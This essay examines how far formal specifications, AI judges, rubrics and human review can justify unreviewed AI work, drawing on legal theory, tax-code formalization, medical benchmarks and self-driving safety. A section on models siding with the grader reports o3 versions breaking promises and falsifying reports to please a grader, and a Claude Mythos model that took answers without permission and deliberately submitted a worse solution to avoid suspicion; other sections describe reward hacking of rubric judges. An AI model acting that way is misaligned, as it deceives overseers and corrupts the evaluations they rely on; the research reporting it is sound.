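The idea of open texture comes from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who in 1945 applied it to most concepts that describe the world. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) recounts how it reached legal philosophy through H. L. A. Hart. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart discusses a rule that no vehicle may enter a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether a bicycle or a pair of roller skates is. Rules for interpreting "vehicle" can reduce the doubt but not end it, because they also use general words.

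Hart thinks a more precise language wouldn't solve this, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and so haven't settled what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. When they banned cars, they chose quiet over the convenience of drivers, but they never weighed quiet against the pleasure of children in electric toy cars. Whoever decides that case has to make a new choice, which makes the aim of the rule more definite.

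Hart's argument also applies to formal specifications. A town could ban everything with wheels and a motor, and a computer could apply that rule perfectly, but the rule would also ban electric wheelchairs. Hart says such rules settle questions "in advance, but also in the dark".

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller denied that even the clear cases depend on wording alone. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts his example of a group that wants to put a working military truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is hard to believe that the rule should keep it out. This example is more troubling for unreviewed AI work than the toy car. A cautious system might recognize the toy car as a doubtful case and ask somebody, but it may not ask about the truck, because the truck clearly fits the wording.

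Courts and professions nevertheless agree about many cases. Hart insisted that people apply most rules, most of the time, without any official's help. Lawyers can get the opposite impression because, as Schauer explains, people rarely go to court over clear cases. Karl Llewellyn, an American legal scholar, wrote that litigated cases are about as unrepresentative of disputes in general as "homicidal mania" is of normal life.

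This agreement could support considerable autonomy without a formal specification. Suppose a city receives 10,000 permit applications, 200 of them unclear, and an AI system refers 180 of the unclear ones and 300 clear ones to a person. People then read 480 applications instead of 10,000, and the system's decisions on the other 20 unclear ones take effect without review. That may be acceptable if applicants can appeal and a bad permit does little harm. But the city would struggle to confirm that the system missed only 20, because unclear cases like Fuller's truck look clear.

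Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, argues that Hart was wrong to think that law must be open-textured, or that legal rules must always give way to unforeseen exceptions. A legal system could apply a ban on vehicles in a park as written, even to a military truck mounted as a war memorial. If he is right, people can sometimes get a formal specification by accepting its mistakes. Filing deadlines work roughly like this. A court may reject a document that arrives a minute late, even if the delay harmed nobody.

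### Planning problems

City planners often begin without agreement on what the problem is. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber called such problems "wicked", unlike "tame" problems such as solving an equation.

A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. If planners blame poverty on a lack of skills, they will look for ways to train people. If they blame it on a lack of nearby jobs, they may build a railway or subsidize employers. Describing the problem therefore means choosing a kind of solution. The problem is never plainly solved, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Their solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and the people affected judge them differently. Planners also can't practise, because once a city has built a freeway through a neighbourhood, it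 can't bring the neighbourhood back to try another route.

Rittel and Webber listed ten properties of "wicked problems", in which results are delayed, aims conflict and people form aims during the work. An AI system could draw up a thousand routes for a freeway and estimate the traffic on each. The city would still have to decide whether it wanted to shorten journeys, reduce pollution or keep neighbourhoods intact, and how much of one aim to give up for another.

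John Alford and Brian Head object in *Wicked and Less Wicked Problems* (2017) that problems are wicked to different degrees. Most large projects also contain tame parts. Engineers can state formally what load a bridge must carry, whatever the council thinks of the road. An AI system could therefore do the bridge calculations with full autonomy while the council chose the route.

### Tax law as a program

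Tax law is a good test of the limits of formal definitions, because much of it describes a calculation. The French tax code fills about 3,500 pages, according to *Programming Languages and Law* (2022). The tax authority calculates people's bills with a program in M, a language it designed in 1990. Researchers worked out a mathematical definition of M and built a new compiler for it, called Mlang. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that Mlang passed all 476 usable tests that the authority's lawyers had written for the 2018 tax rules. This is strong evidence that Mlang reproduces the authority's calculations, but it doesn't prove that those calculations follow the law.

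*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes a programming language in which lawyers and programmers work together from the text of the law, putting the code next to the paragraph it represents. At one French administration, lawyers had previously written a specification in ordinary French and handed it to programmers, who spent hours on the phone asking what it meant.

Laws usually give a general rule first and its exceptions later. Section 121 of the US tax code lets people who sell their main home leave some of the profit out of their taxable income. The limit is $250,000, but a later paragraph raises it to $500,000 for certain married couples who file a joint return. Catala handles this with default logic, in which a rule holds unless an exception applies. In simplified form:

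limit = $500,000 if the couple meet the conditions for joint returns

limit = $250,000 otherwise

The program checks the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, it uses that exception's value, and if none applies, it uses the general rule. If two apply and nobody has ranked them, it stops and shows where they conflict. A single person with a profit of $400,000 would have to count $150,000 as income, while a couple who met the conditions would count none of it.

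Merigoux and colleagues proved in F*, a proof assistant, that the most delicate step of compiling Catala preserves the meaning of the code. The proof took one person-month and about 3,500 lines, and it doesn't cover every feature of the language. The working compiler uses a separate version of that step, about 100 lines long, which they compared with the proved version by eye. More importantly, the theorem is about the compiler. Checking that the Catala code matches the statute is a different task, called validation. *CUTECat* (2024), which describes a tool for testing such code, warns that translating law into code is itself legal interpretation and can be wrong even when lawyers take part.

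Section 121, for example, applies if the seller "owned and used" the home as a principal residence for periods adding up to two years out of the last five. This could mean that the ownership and use must happen at the same time, or that they count separately. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) notes that Catala's version assumes one of these readings. Suppose a tenant lives in a house for two years, buys it, moves out the same day, and rents it to somebody else for two years before selling. She has owned it for two years and lived in it for two years, but not at the same time. Catala's version tests ownership and use separately, so she qualifies. A US Treasury regulation confirms that reading. It also allows "two years" to mean either 24 full months or 730 days, a detail the statute leaves out but a programmer has to supply.

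Legal texts often don't specify whether one month after 31 January is the last day of February or the first of March. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes an addition to Catala's compiler that looks for calculations whose result depends on which date is used, so that lawyers only have to settle those cases.

The Catala language requires programmers to choose which of two clashing rules has priority. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) describes an alternative, which is to give the rules to an automatic solver that searches for situations the statute leaves open. The solver seems better for finding what the law leaves unsettled. Catala produces a program that people can run, but later users may not realize that a programmer made a legal decision.

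Translating law into code can also expose mistakes in existing programs. Merigoux and colleagues turned the French rules on family benefits, spread over 27 articles of law, into about 1,500 lines of Catala, including the legal text. Their program's results matched those of the official online calculator wherever they could compare the two. But when they read the calculator's source code, they found it ignored a special rule for families with one child in France's overseas territories. The calculator's developers corrected the error.

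Lawyers are less reliable at finding mistakes in the code. Merigoux and colleagues reversed one "≤" sign in the code for part of Section 121 and showed it to 18 law students who had never programmed. By the end of a two-hour session, seven students were willing to certify that the code did exactly what the law required, and only two of those seven had spotted the error. The researchers found this encouraging for beginners, but this kind of review is a poor safeguard, as were the reviews of formal rules in the MIT experiments.

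AI systems can now do much of the translation. *Law And Order* (2026) describes a method that represents each cell of a tax form as a small function, then tests and corrects the functions using sample tax returns in which every cell's value is known. This should catch many arithmetic errors, but it won't reveal an ambiguity in the law if the program follows the same interpretation as whoever prepared the sample returns. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes training legal AI on formalized law. It cites an experiment in which 88.8% of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote for French tax law was syntactically valid, but valid syntax is little evidence that the code would calculate tax bills correctly.

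Even a perfect program depends on facts that can take judgment to establish. Merigoux and colleagues limit Catala to areas of law expected to need little interpretation, but their version of Section 121 still takes as input the dates when a house was the seller's principal residence. If a person divides the year between two houses, somebody has to decide which one is the principal residence before the calculation can begin.

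### Writing "reasonable care" as a rule

People who injure others through carelessness may have to pay damages, and the usual test is whether they took reasonable care. The US Supreme Court once tried to make this more precise for railway crossings. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), it held that drivers must stop and look, and must get out of the vehicle if they can't otherwise be sure that no train is near. As a formula, this is roughly

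careful ⇔ stopped ∧ looked ∧ (had a clear view ∨ got out to look)

A computer could apply this rule to a video of the crossing. But suppose parked wagons block the driver's view. He gets out, as the rule requires, walks forward and sees 400 metres of empty track. He needs 20 seconds to get back in and drive across, but a train that was just out of sight, travelling at 25 metres per second, arrives in 16. Obeying the rule has put him in danger, and he might have been safer crossing at once while listening for the train. In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), the court limited its rule for reasons like this.

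One could add exceptions to the rule. Hart mentions a driver at the crossing who is rushing a man to hospital before he bleeds to death. An exception for emergencies would cover that driver, but "emergency" is open-textured too. It might or might not include a broken arm or a woman in early labour.

A more general formula may do better. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that people are careless if they fail to take a precaution when

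B < P · L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it and L the loss if the accident happens. The formula resembles the earlier calculation of when review pays. Suppose a guard on a machine costs $30,000 and would prevent a 1% chance of a fatal accident. If L means lost earnings, a worker who would have earned another $5 million makes P · L equal to $50,000, and the owner has to fit the guard. For a worker close to retirement who would have earned another $200,000, P · L is only $2,000, and the owner can leave the machine as it is. Few people would accept that the older worker deserves less protection.

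Even if the rule gave every life the same value, somebody would have to choose that value. They would also have to decide what the owner should have known about the risk, and whether a precaution counts as a bigger burden for a poor owner than for a rich one. These failures don't prove that a complete rule is impossible, and a long enough one might give the right answer in every case anybody has thought of. But nobody could prove that it was complete, because people could check it only against the judgments it was supposed to replace.

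### Prediction and authority

If an AI system could perfectly predict every verdict about reasonable care, people could ask it what a court would decide, without anyone having to write the standard down. They would still have to decide whether the system's answer should count as the verdict.

Hart explains the difference with a game. Players can keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule. If they appoint an official scorer, his rulings are final even when they are wrong. A spectator who correctly predicts every ruling still has no power to award a run. The scorer has a duty to apply the scoring rule, so he can make mistakes. If the score were whatever he chose, people would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion".

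A system that predicts verdicts perfectly also predicts the judges' mistakes, much as a new program that matches an old one copies its bugs. If judges started to follow the predictions, the system's accuracy would no longer be evidence of anything, because the predictions would be causing the verdicts.

People who are equally able to read a rule often still dispute who has the authority to interpret it. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, gives the hypothetical example of a scooter rider who decides that a ban on vehicles covers only vehicles that endanger pedestrians. A police officer disagrees and fines him. The rider's interpretation may be better, but only the officer can issue a fine. To get it overturned, the rider has to persuade a court, which has authority over both of them.

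Parliaments could give an AI system that sort of authority, but they have reasons to refuse. One is that citizens can question a human official, appeal to the official's superiors and vote out the government that appointed the official. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that public decisions lose legitimacy if people can no longer take part in them or understand them, even if the results improve. Another reason comes from Hart's account of open texture, in which judges partly decide what a standard will mean in future. A system trained to predict past verdicts has no obvious basis for deciding that society's view of reasonable care ought to change. European data protection law already reflects some of these concerns by giving people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious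 effects.

The law professor Eugene Volokh argues the other side in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He would evaluate an AI judge by its written opinions. If a panel of experts found them at least as persuasive as those of human judges, he sees no good reason to insist on a human. Insisting on one could also do serious harm. If human judges wrongly jail 300 people out of 10,000 and an AI system would wrongly jail 100, keeping the human judges means that 200 more people are wrongly jailed, and it is hard to see how they benefit from a person having made the mistake. Human involvement doesn't guarantee accountability either, since an official who approves hundreds of AI decisions a day without reading them mainly serves as someone to blame.

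Volokh's argument is persuasive where people agree on what counts as a mistake, such as jailing someone who didn't commit the crime. It is weaker where the decision itself sets the standard, because then nobody can count the mistakes. In the kidney example, an accurate system could allocate every organ without a doctor checking the arithmetic. But no amount of accuracy would justify letting the system choose w, and patients should know who chose it and how they can get it changed.

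## How well AI judges, rubrics and human reviewers stand in for a specification

Doctors can't write a formal specification of good medical advice, but they can list what a good answer to one particular patient should contain. A rubric is such a list, with a weight for each criterion. A person or an AI judge, which is a language model that grades another AI system's work, decides which criteria an answer meets. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues turn those decisions into a number with the formula

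score = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a user describes sudden chest pain. The rubric gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 6 for warning them not to drive and 4 for asking what medicines they take. An answer that does everything except warn against driving scores 14/20 = 0.7.

HealthBench, a widely used set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, also subtracts points for harmful content. If an answer loses 10 points for calling the pain harmless but meets all three criteria, it still scores 0.5, so good advice partly makes up for a dangerous mistake. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by giving no points to any answer with a safety-critical error. Both scoring rules reflect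 a judgment about what matters in medicine and apply it consistently.

### Training on rubrics

Developers use these scores to train models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, the judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A company could also use the scores to accept work without human review, for example by sending patients any answer that scores above 0.8. The judge would then play the same role as the kernel in mathematics.

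Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions, using 7 to 20 criteria per question that a stronger model had written from a reference answer. On HealthBench, the trained model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's overall marks out of ten. Similar training on science questions brought a 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench test, so some of the 31% gain may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The 7% gain is firmer evidence because GPQA-Diamond has fixed answers.

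A further comparison on 1,000 HealthBench conversations shows where the improvement came from. Training on a judge's overall marks gave a score of 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% when the judge was shown a reference answer, and to 32.0% when it instead used a rubric written without one. A rubric written from the reference answer gave 35.9%, about the same as the 34.8% for rubrics written by people.

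The best evidence that rubric training produces work people prefer comes from Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained a model to write research plans, using goals and rubrics that another model extracted from published papers. Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans for 100 goals and preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. The experts also rated 84% of the rubric criteria as necessary for a good plan, but they judged the trained model's plan more feasible in only 36% of comparisons.

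*RubricHub* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained using about 110,000 generated rubrics scored higher than GPT-5 on HealthBench. Since HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, this result doesn't show that doctors or patients would prefer the smaller model.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI judges and rubrics might not stand in well for a specification. The researchers trained a model on medical rubrics with a fairly accurate judge, then had three stronger AI judges compare its answers with the original model's. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they weren't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for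 conciseness.

Much of this is due to how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted material. Experts can list the facts an answer should mention but not everything it might get wrong. An AI system can therefore satisfy such a rubric perfectly and give worse advice, much as a sorting program can meet a weak formal specification without sorting anything. The evidence here is only the opinion of three AI judges, although they all agreed on the direction of the change.

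Mistakes by the judge add to the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues used the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked the criteria it had newly credited the model with meeting. Three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of these credits early in training on medical tasks and 65% by the end. With the better judge in place of GPT-4o-mini, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. A common mistake was to give full credit for half a criterion, such as accepting "stop taking the drug" when the criterion also required "and call your doctor".

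Rubrics can also make existing checks stricter. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes training models on mathematics with a rubric that penalizes spurious reasoning that a check of the final answer would miss.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers test an AI judge by having it grade answers that experts have also graded, then counting how often the verdicts match. The raw count can mislead. Suppose two reviewers each approve 80% of cases and agree on 85%. If each had approved cases at random at that rate, they would both approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

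κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. A judge that approved everything would agree with either reviewer 80% of the time, but its κ would be 0.

*LAMUS* (2026) sets out a common convention in which kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". These labels are a poor guide to whether a judge can safely replace a reviewer. Among 1,000 cases, the two reviewers in the example both approve 725 and both reject 125. Each also approves 75 cases that the other rejects. If one of them is always right, the other approves 75 of the 200 bad cases, or 37.5%. With the same approval rates and a kappa of 0.8, the second reviewer would still approve 16% of the bad cases. The share of bad cases approved matters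 more than kappa when nobody reads the work afterwards.

### How far experts and AI judges agree

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion, and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. Most of the variation in verdicts was specific to the case. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of it, so differences in strictness were not the main reason for disagreement. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Asking patients for more information might therefore reduce disagreement, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

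Several recent studies compare experts' agreement with each other to an AI judge's agreement with experts. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan and had two physicians grade an answer to each. Zhao and colleagues graded a model's reasoning about laboratory reports. Outside medicine, *NormasTCU* (2026) covers the relevance of Brazilian regulatory texts to searches, and *DeepSurvey* (2026) covers the quality of AI-written academic surveys, a task somewhat like peer review. The table gives kappa for each:

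| Work graded | Experts with each other | AI judge with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice in Japan (Hisada and colleagues) | 0.51 | 0.70 (labels settled after discussion) |
| Reasoning about laboratory reports (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.81 | 0.86 (majority of three physicians) |
| Relevance of regulatory texts (*NormasTCU*) | 0.55 to 0.73 | mostly 0.41 to 0.60 |
| Academic surveys (*DeepSurvey*) | 0.70 | 0.65 |

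The AI judge in the first medical row looks roughly as good as a physician at this task, and no better. The medical rows seem to show AI judges doing better than physicians, but the first row's comparison is unfair because the judge's verdicts were compared with labels that physicians had settled after resolving their disagreements. Such labels contain fewer slips than one physician's first opinion. On another measure of agreement with the settled labels, the judge scored 0.851 and the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, though this comparison favours the physicians, whose own verdicts helped to produce the labels.

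An AI judge's measured agreement with experts can vary greatly depending on which expert judgments it is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of earlier studies, found a median kappa of 0.78 between AI judges and experts. But in one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority only 51% of the time.

A high overall agreement score can also hide criteria on which AI judges do poorly. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested a panel of three AI judges on replies to users with signs of psychosis. The panel's kappa with the human consensus was 0.74 overall, 0.97 for whether the reply failed to refer the user to help, and only 0.34 for whether it embellished what the user had said. A clinic could reasonably let the panel check for referrals and have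 a person check for embellishment, which could feed a delusion.

Research plans were even harder to grade. In Goel and colleagues' study, the kappa between the majority verdict of three frontier models and the experts' verdict was only 0.30. The experts tended to be lenient, marking a criterion as met if the plan addressed it at all. Averaged over many plans, the models' scores can still show which of two systems writes better plans, because many individual errors cancel out, but they are a poor basis for accepting any single plan.

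An AI judge can agree with people more closely than they agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 models against people whose average kappa with each other was 0.80. It placed 27 models in its top tier, including four labelled "super-consistent". Such a judge may avoid individuals' random slips, but its agreement with people can't show that it catches errors they all miss.

### Biases and shared errors

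AI judges tend to favour long answers, flattery, self-praise and particular formats. Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, normal and detailed answers to the same medical questions, and the scores rose with length. Some of that rise may be deserved, since a longer answer can include more of what the patient needs.

To see what training does with such a bias, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added one deliberately. Their judge's score was

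score = ordinary score + 0.5 · b

where b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as praising itself, and 0 otherwise. A mediocre answer worth 0.4 could then beat a good one worth 0.7 by calling itself excellent. Before training, their small model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training with the ordinary judge raised this to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. In two of their eight settings, the model never learned to exploit the bias. A bonus this large exaggerates the damage a typical judge would do, but the experiment shows how training can turn a judge's preference into a worse model.

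Using another AI system as the judge doesn't help much if both make the same mistakes. Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers wrong, and a judge catches 90% of the errors it doesn't share. If it shares none, 1% of all answers are wrong and get through. If 40% of the errors come from a false belief that the judge shares, it approves all of those and misses a tenth of the rest, so 4.6% of all answers are wrong and get through. Three copies of the judge might catch more of the unshared errors, but they would all approve the shared ones.

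Something similar happened with the research plans, where a copy of the original model did the grading. As training went on, this grader rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while a stronger outside model rated them as less so. The human experts' doubts about feasibility suggest that the outside model was right. In *NormasTCU*, the AI judges agreed with each other (kappas from 0.63 to 0.91) more than with people, and they were generally too generous. The highest kappa compares one model with itself under two instructions, so counting its two verdicts as separate opinions would greatly overstate the evidence.

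### Models that side with the grader

Training can also teach a model to pursue whatever its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, this model behaves the same as one that follows the developers' intentions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two models apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

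They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a reinforcement learning run aimed at capability, with no safety training, and trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents might describe a grader that rewards single quotation marks in code and company leaders who want double ones. Another copy's documents would swap those preferences. The choice of quotation mark doesn't affect whether a program works, so if each copy adopts the style its grader is said to reward, the difference between the copies shows how strongly the model favors the grader's preference over the leaders'.

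Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law used as a control. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training.

Højmark and colleagues also tested the model on a moral choice. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when those preferences were swapped. The early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

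The late version had broken the promise about as often before it read any documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that the documents made it dishonest. But the 9% shows that the model's honesty depended heavily on whether it expected the grader to reward honesty. These were unfinished versions of an older model, and safety training may reduce the effect. Still, if a model behaves well because it expects a grade, a high score from a judge is weaker evidence of how it will behave when its work isn't reviewed. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained access to the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

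### Human reviewers under the same tests

A human reviewer who sees an AI system's answer first may go along with it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A company that measured how well its reviewers work without seeing AI answers would badly overestimate how many AI errors they catch.

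Hiding where the work came from reduces this risk. In Hisada and colleagues' project, specialists adapted each rubric to Japan, choosing a plain translation, an AI draft or their own wording. Two other physicians then reviewed the result without knowing who or what had written each criterion. They objected to 14.1% of the plain translations, 6.7% of the specialists' own rewrites and 5.0% of the AI drafts. This shows that the reviewers had no general prejudice for or against AI drafts. It doesn't show that AI drafts are safe to use unread, because the specialists had already discarded drafts they disliked.

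Reviewers' attention also fades. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed noticeably more after the first half hour. Rare errors are harder to catch even when the reviewer is fresh. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people looking for tools in pictures of cluttered luggage missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. If reviewing AI work is similar, review becomes less valuable as AI systems improve, because there are fewer errors to find and reviewers find a smaller share of them.

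Experts' reference answers can also be wrong. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from physicists, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. They asked for numerical answers to avoid needing an AI judge, which they considered an extra source of error. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have got several problems wrong. The physicists then found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. After they corrected these, Astra's answers turned out to be right, and its final score was 49 out of 50. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) likewise reports that expert re-grading exposed faulty evaluations in leading physics tests.

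Errors in answer keys matter more as AI systems improve. Suppose 5 of 100 reference answers are wrong and a system solves 98 of the problems. It will seem to fail about seven, five of them because the key is wrong. If the system solves only 50, it will seem to fail about 52, two or three of them because the key is wrong. Rechecking apparent failures corrects these mistakes, but it can't reveal cases where the system and the key give the same wrong answer.

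### What a success rate in freelance work permits

Freelance work often has neither an answer key nor a complete rubric. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real projects that clients paid freelancers to do, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

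A success rate of 41.3% can justify trying an AI system first and having a person review the result. Suppose a firm would pay a professional $600 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20 and a reliable review costs $60. If the firm hires the professional whenever the attempt fails, the average cost is $80 + 0.587 × $600 ≈ $432. At the 2025 success rate, the average would have been $665, more than the cost of hiring the professional from the start.

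The same rate doesn't justify delivering the work unread, since nearly six clients in ten would get something worse than a professional's work. An AI judge would help, but perhaps not enough. If it wrongly approved 10% of the bad projects and wrongly rejected 10% of the good ones, about 14% of the approved projects would be bad. With an agent that succeeds 2.5% of the time, about 81% of the projects the same judge approved would be bad because, as in the earlier calculation about hard tasks, the agent would produce far more bad work than good.

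The overall rate also doesn't show how bad the failures are or which projects they affect. An ugly logo wastes some of a client's time, while a wrong measurement in a building plan could do far more harm. A firm that sells only one kind of work could have people grade a few hundred of the agent's results without knowing who made them. It would then have a success rate for its own projects and a record of the harm the failures would have caused.

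## Autonomy granted on measured results in driving and medicine

Regulators have granted AI systems full autonomy in driving and eye screening on the basis of measured results, and Utah is testing whether to do the same for prescription renewals. If these permissions are well founded, AI systems can work safely without review even when there is no complete formal specification.

### A formula for keeping a safe distance

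Engineers have written formal specifications for parts of driving. The best known is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* while at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. RSS aims to guarantee only that a car never causes an accident, because a car surrounded by traffic can't stop others from hitting it. It expresses five common-sense rules mathematically, including not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor.

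The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. Let v be the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car. The rear car takes time ρ to respond, may accelerate by up to a in that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car never brakes harder than B. The smallest safe gap is

d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B)

The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last term is the distance in which the front car can stop. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, about 67 miles an hour, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The gap has to be 15 + 0.25 + 96.1 − 56.25 ≈ 55 metres.

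The proof that this is enough uses induction, like the insertion sort proof. Before the cars can collide, the gap must shrink to d. At that point the rear car has to respond, and the formula leaves enough room for both cars to stop. Once the gap is safe again, the same argument applies to the next time it shrinks. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of this part of RSS in a theorem prover and a way to turn the model into code that keeps the guarantee.

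The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than B. If it brakes at 10 in the example, the safe gap is 66 metres, and a car following 55 metres behind could hit it. Engineers could avoid this by assuming that any car might stop instantly, but the gap would then be 111 metres, too long for traffic to flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the limits. As with the weight on waiting time in the kidney example, somebody has to choose B before a computer can apply the rule. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving "fundamentally social", because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

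RSS also leaves out much of what people mean by good driving. The formula assumes the speeds and the gap are known, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues need a separate, statistical argument about errors in the car's sensors. A car that never moves satisfies the formula. The formula has no term for traffic cones or for a police officer holding back traffic. Drivers also occasionally have to break ordinary rules. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of crossing briefly to the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash.

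### Comparing the car with a good driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles under which self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British courts already use nearly the same words to decide whether a person drove dangerously.

This is an open-textured standard, and no program can calculate it from positions and speeds. Usefully, it also covers situations nobody foresaw, because a court or regulator can ask what a good driver would have done. Much of the existing guidance for drivers relies on similar judgment. Under the Highway Code, drivers who have overtaken should return to the left as soon as they can, but not cut in. Instructors teach learners what that means on a particular road.

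Hollander, an engineer whose company sells testing tools for autonomous vehicles, describes the starting specification for many AI drivers in *Spec bugs* (2025) as "Imitate good human drivers, but drive even safer". Engineers then add checks as they discover what they forgot. One of Hollander's examples is a delivery robot that stood still and blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement. Probably nobody had considered that a robot could be dangerous while standing still.

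### Waymo's record and the closed lanes

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and nobody approves a turn or a lane change before the car makes it. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

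Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on how well it chose the comparison. But even if the true human rate were only half of Waymo's estimate, its cars would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes. The same calculation can be applied to the British standard of careful and competent drivers, which is stricter than the average because average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If careful and competent drivers have half as many injury crashes as average ones, Waymo's cars have 18 for every 50 of theirs.

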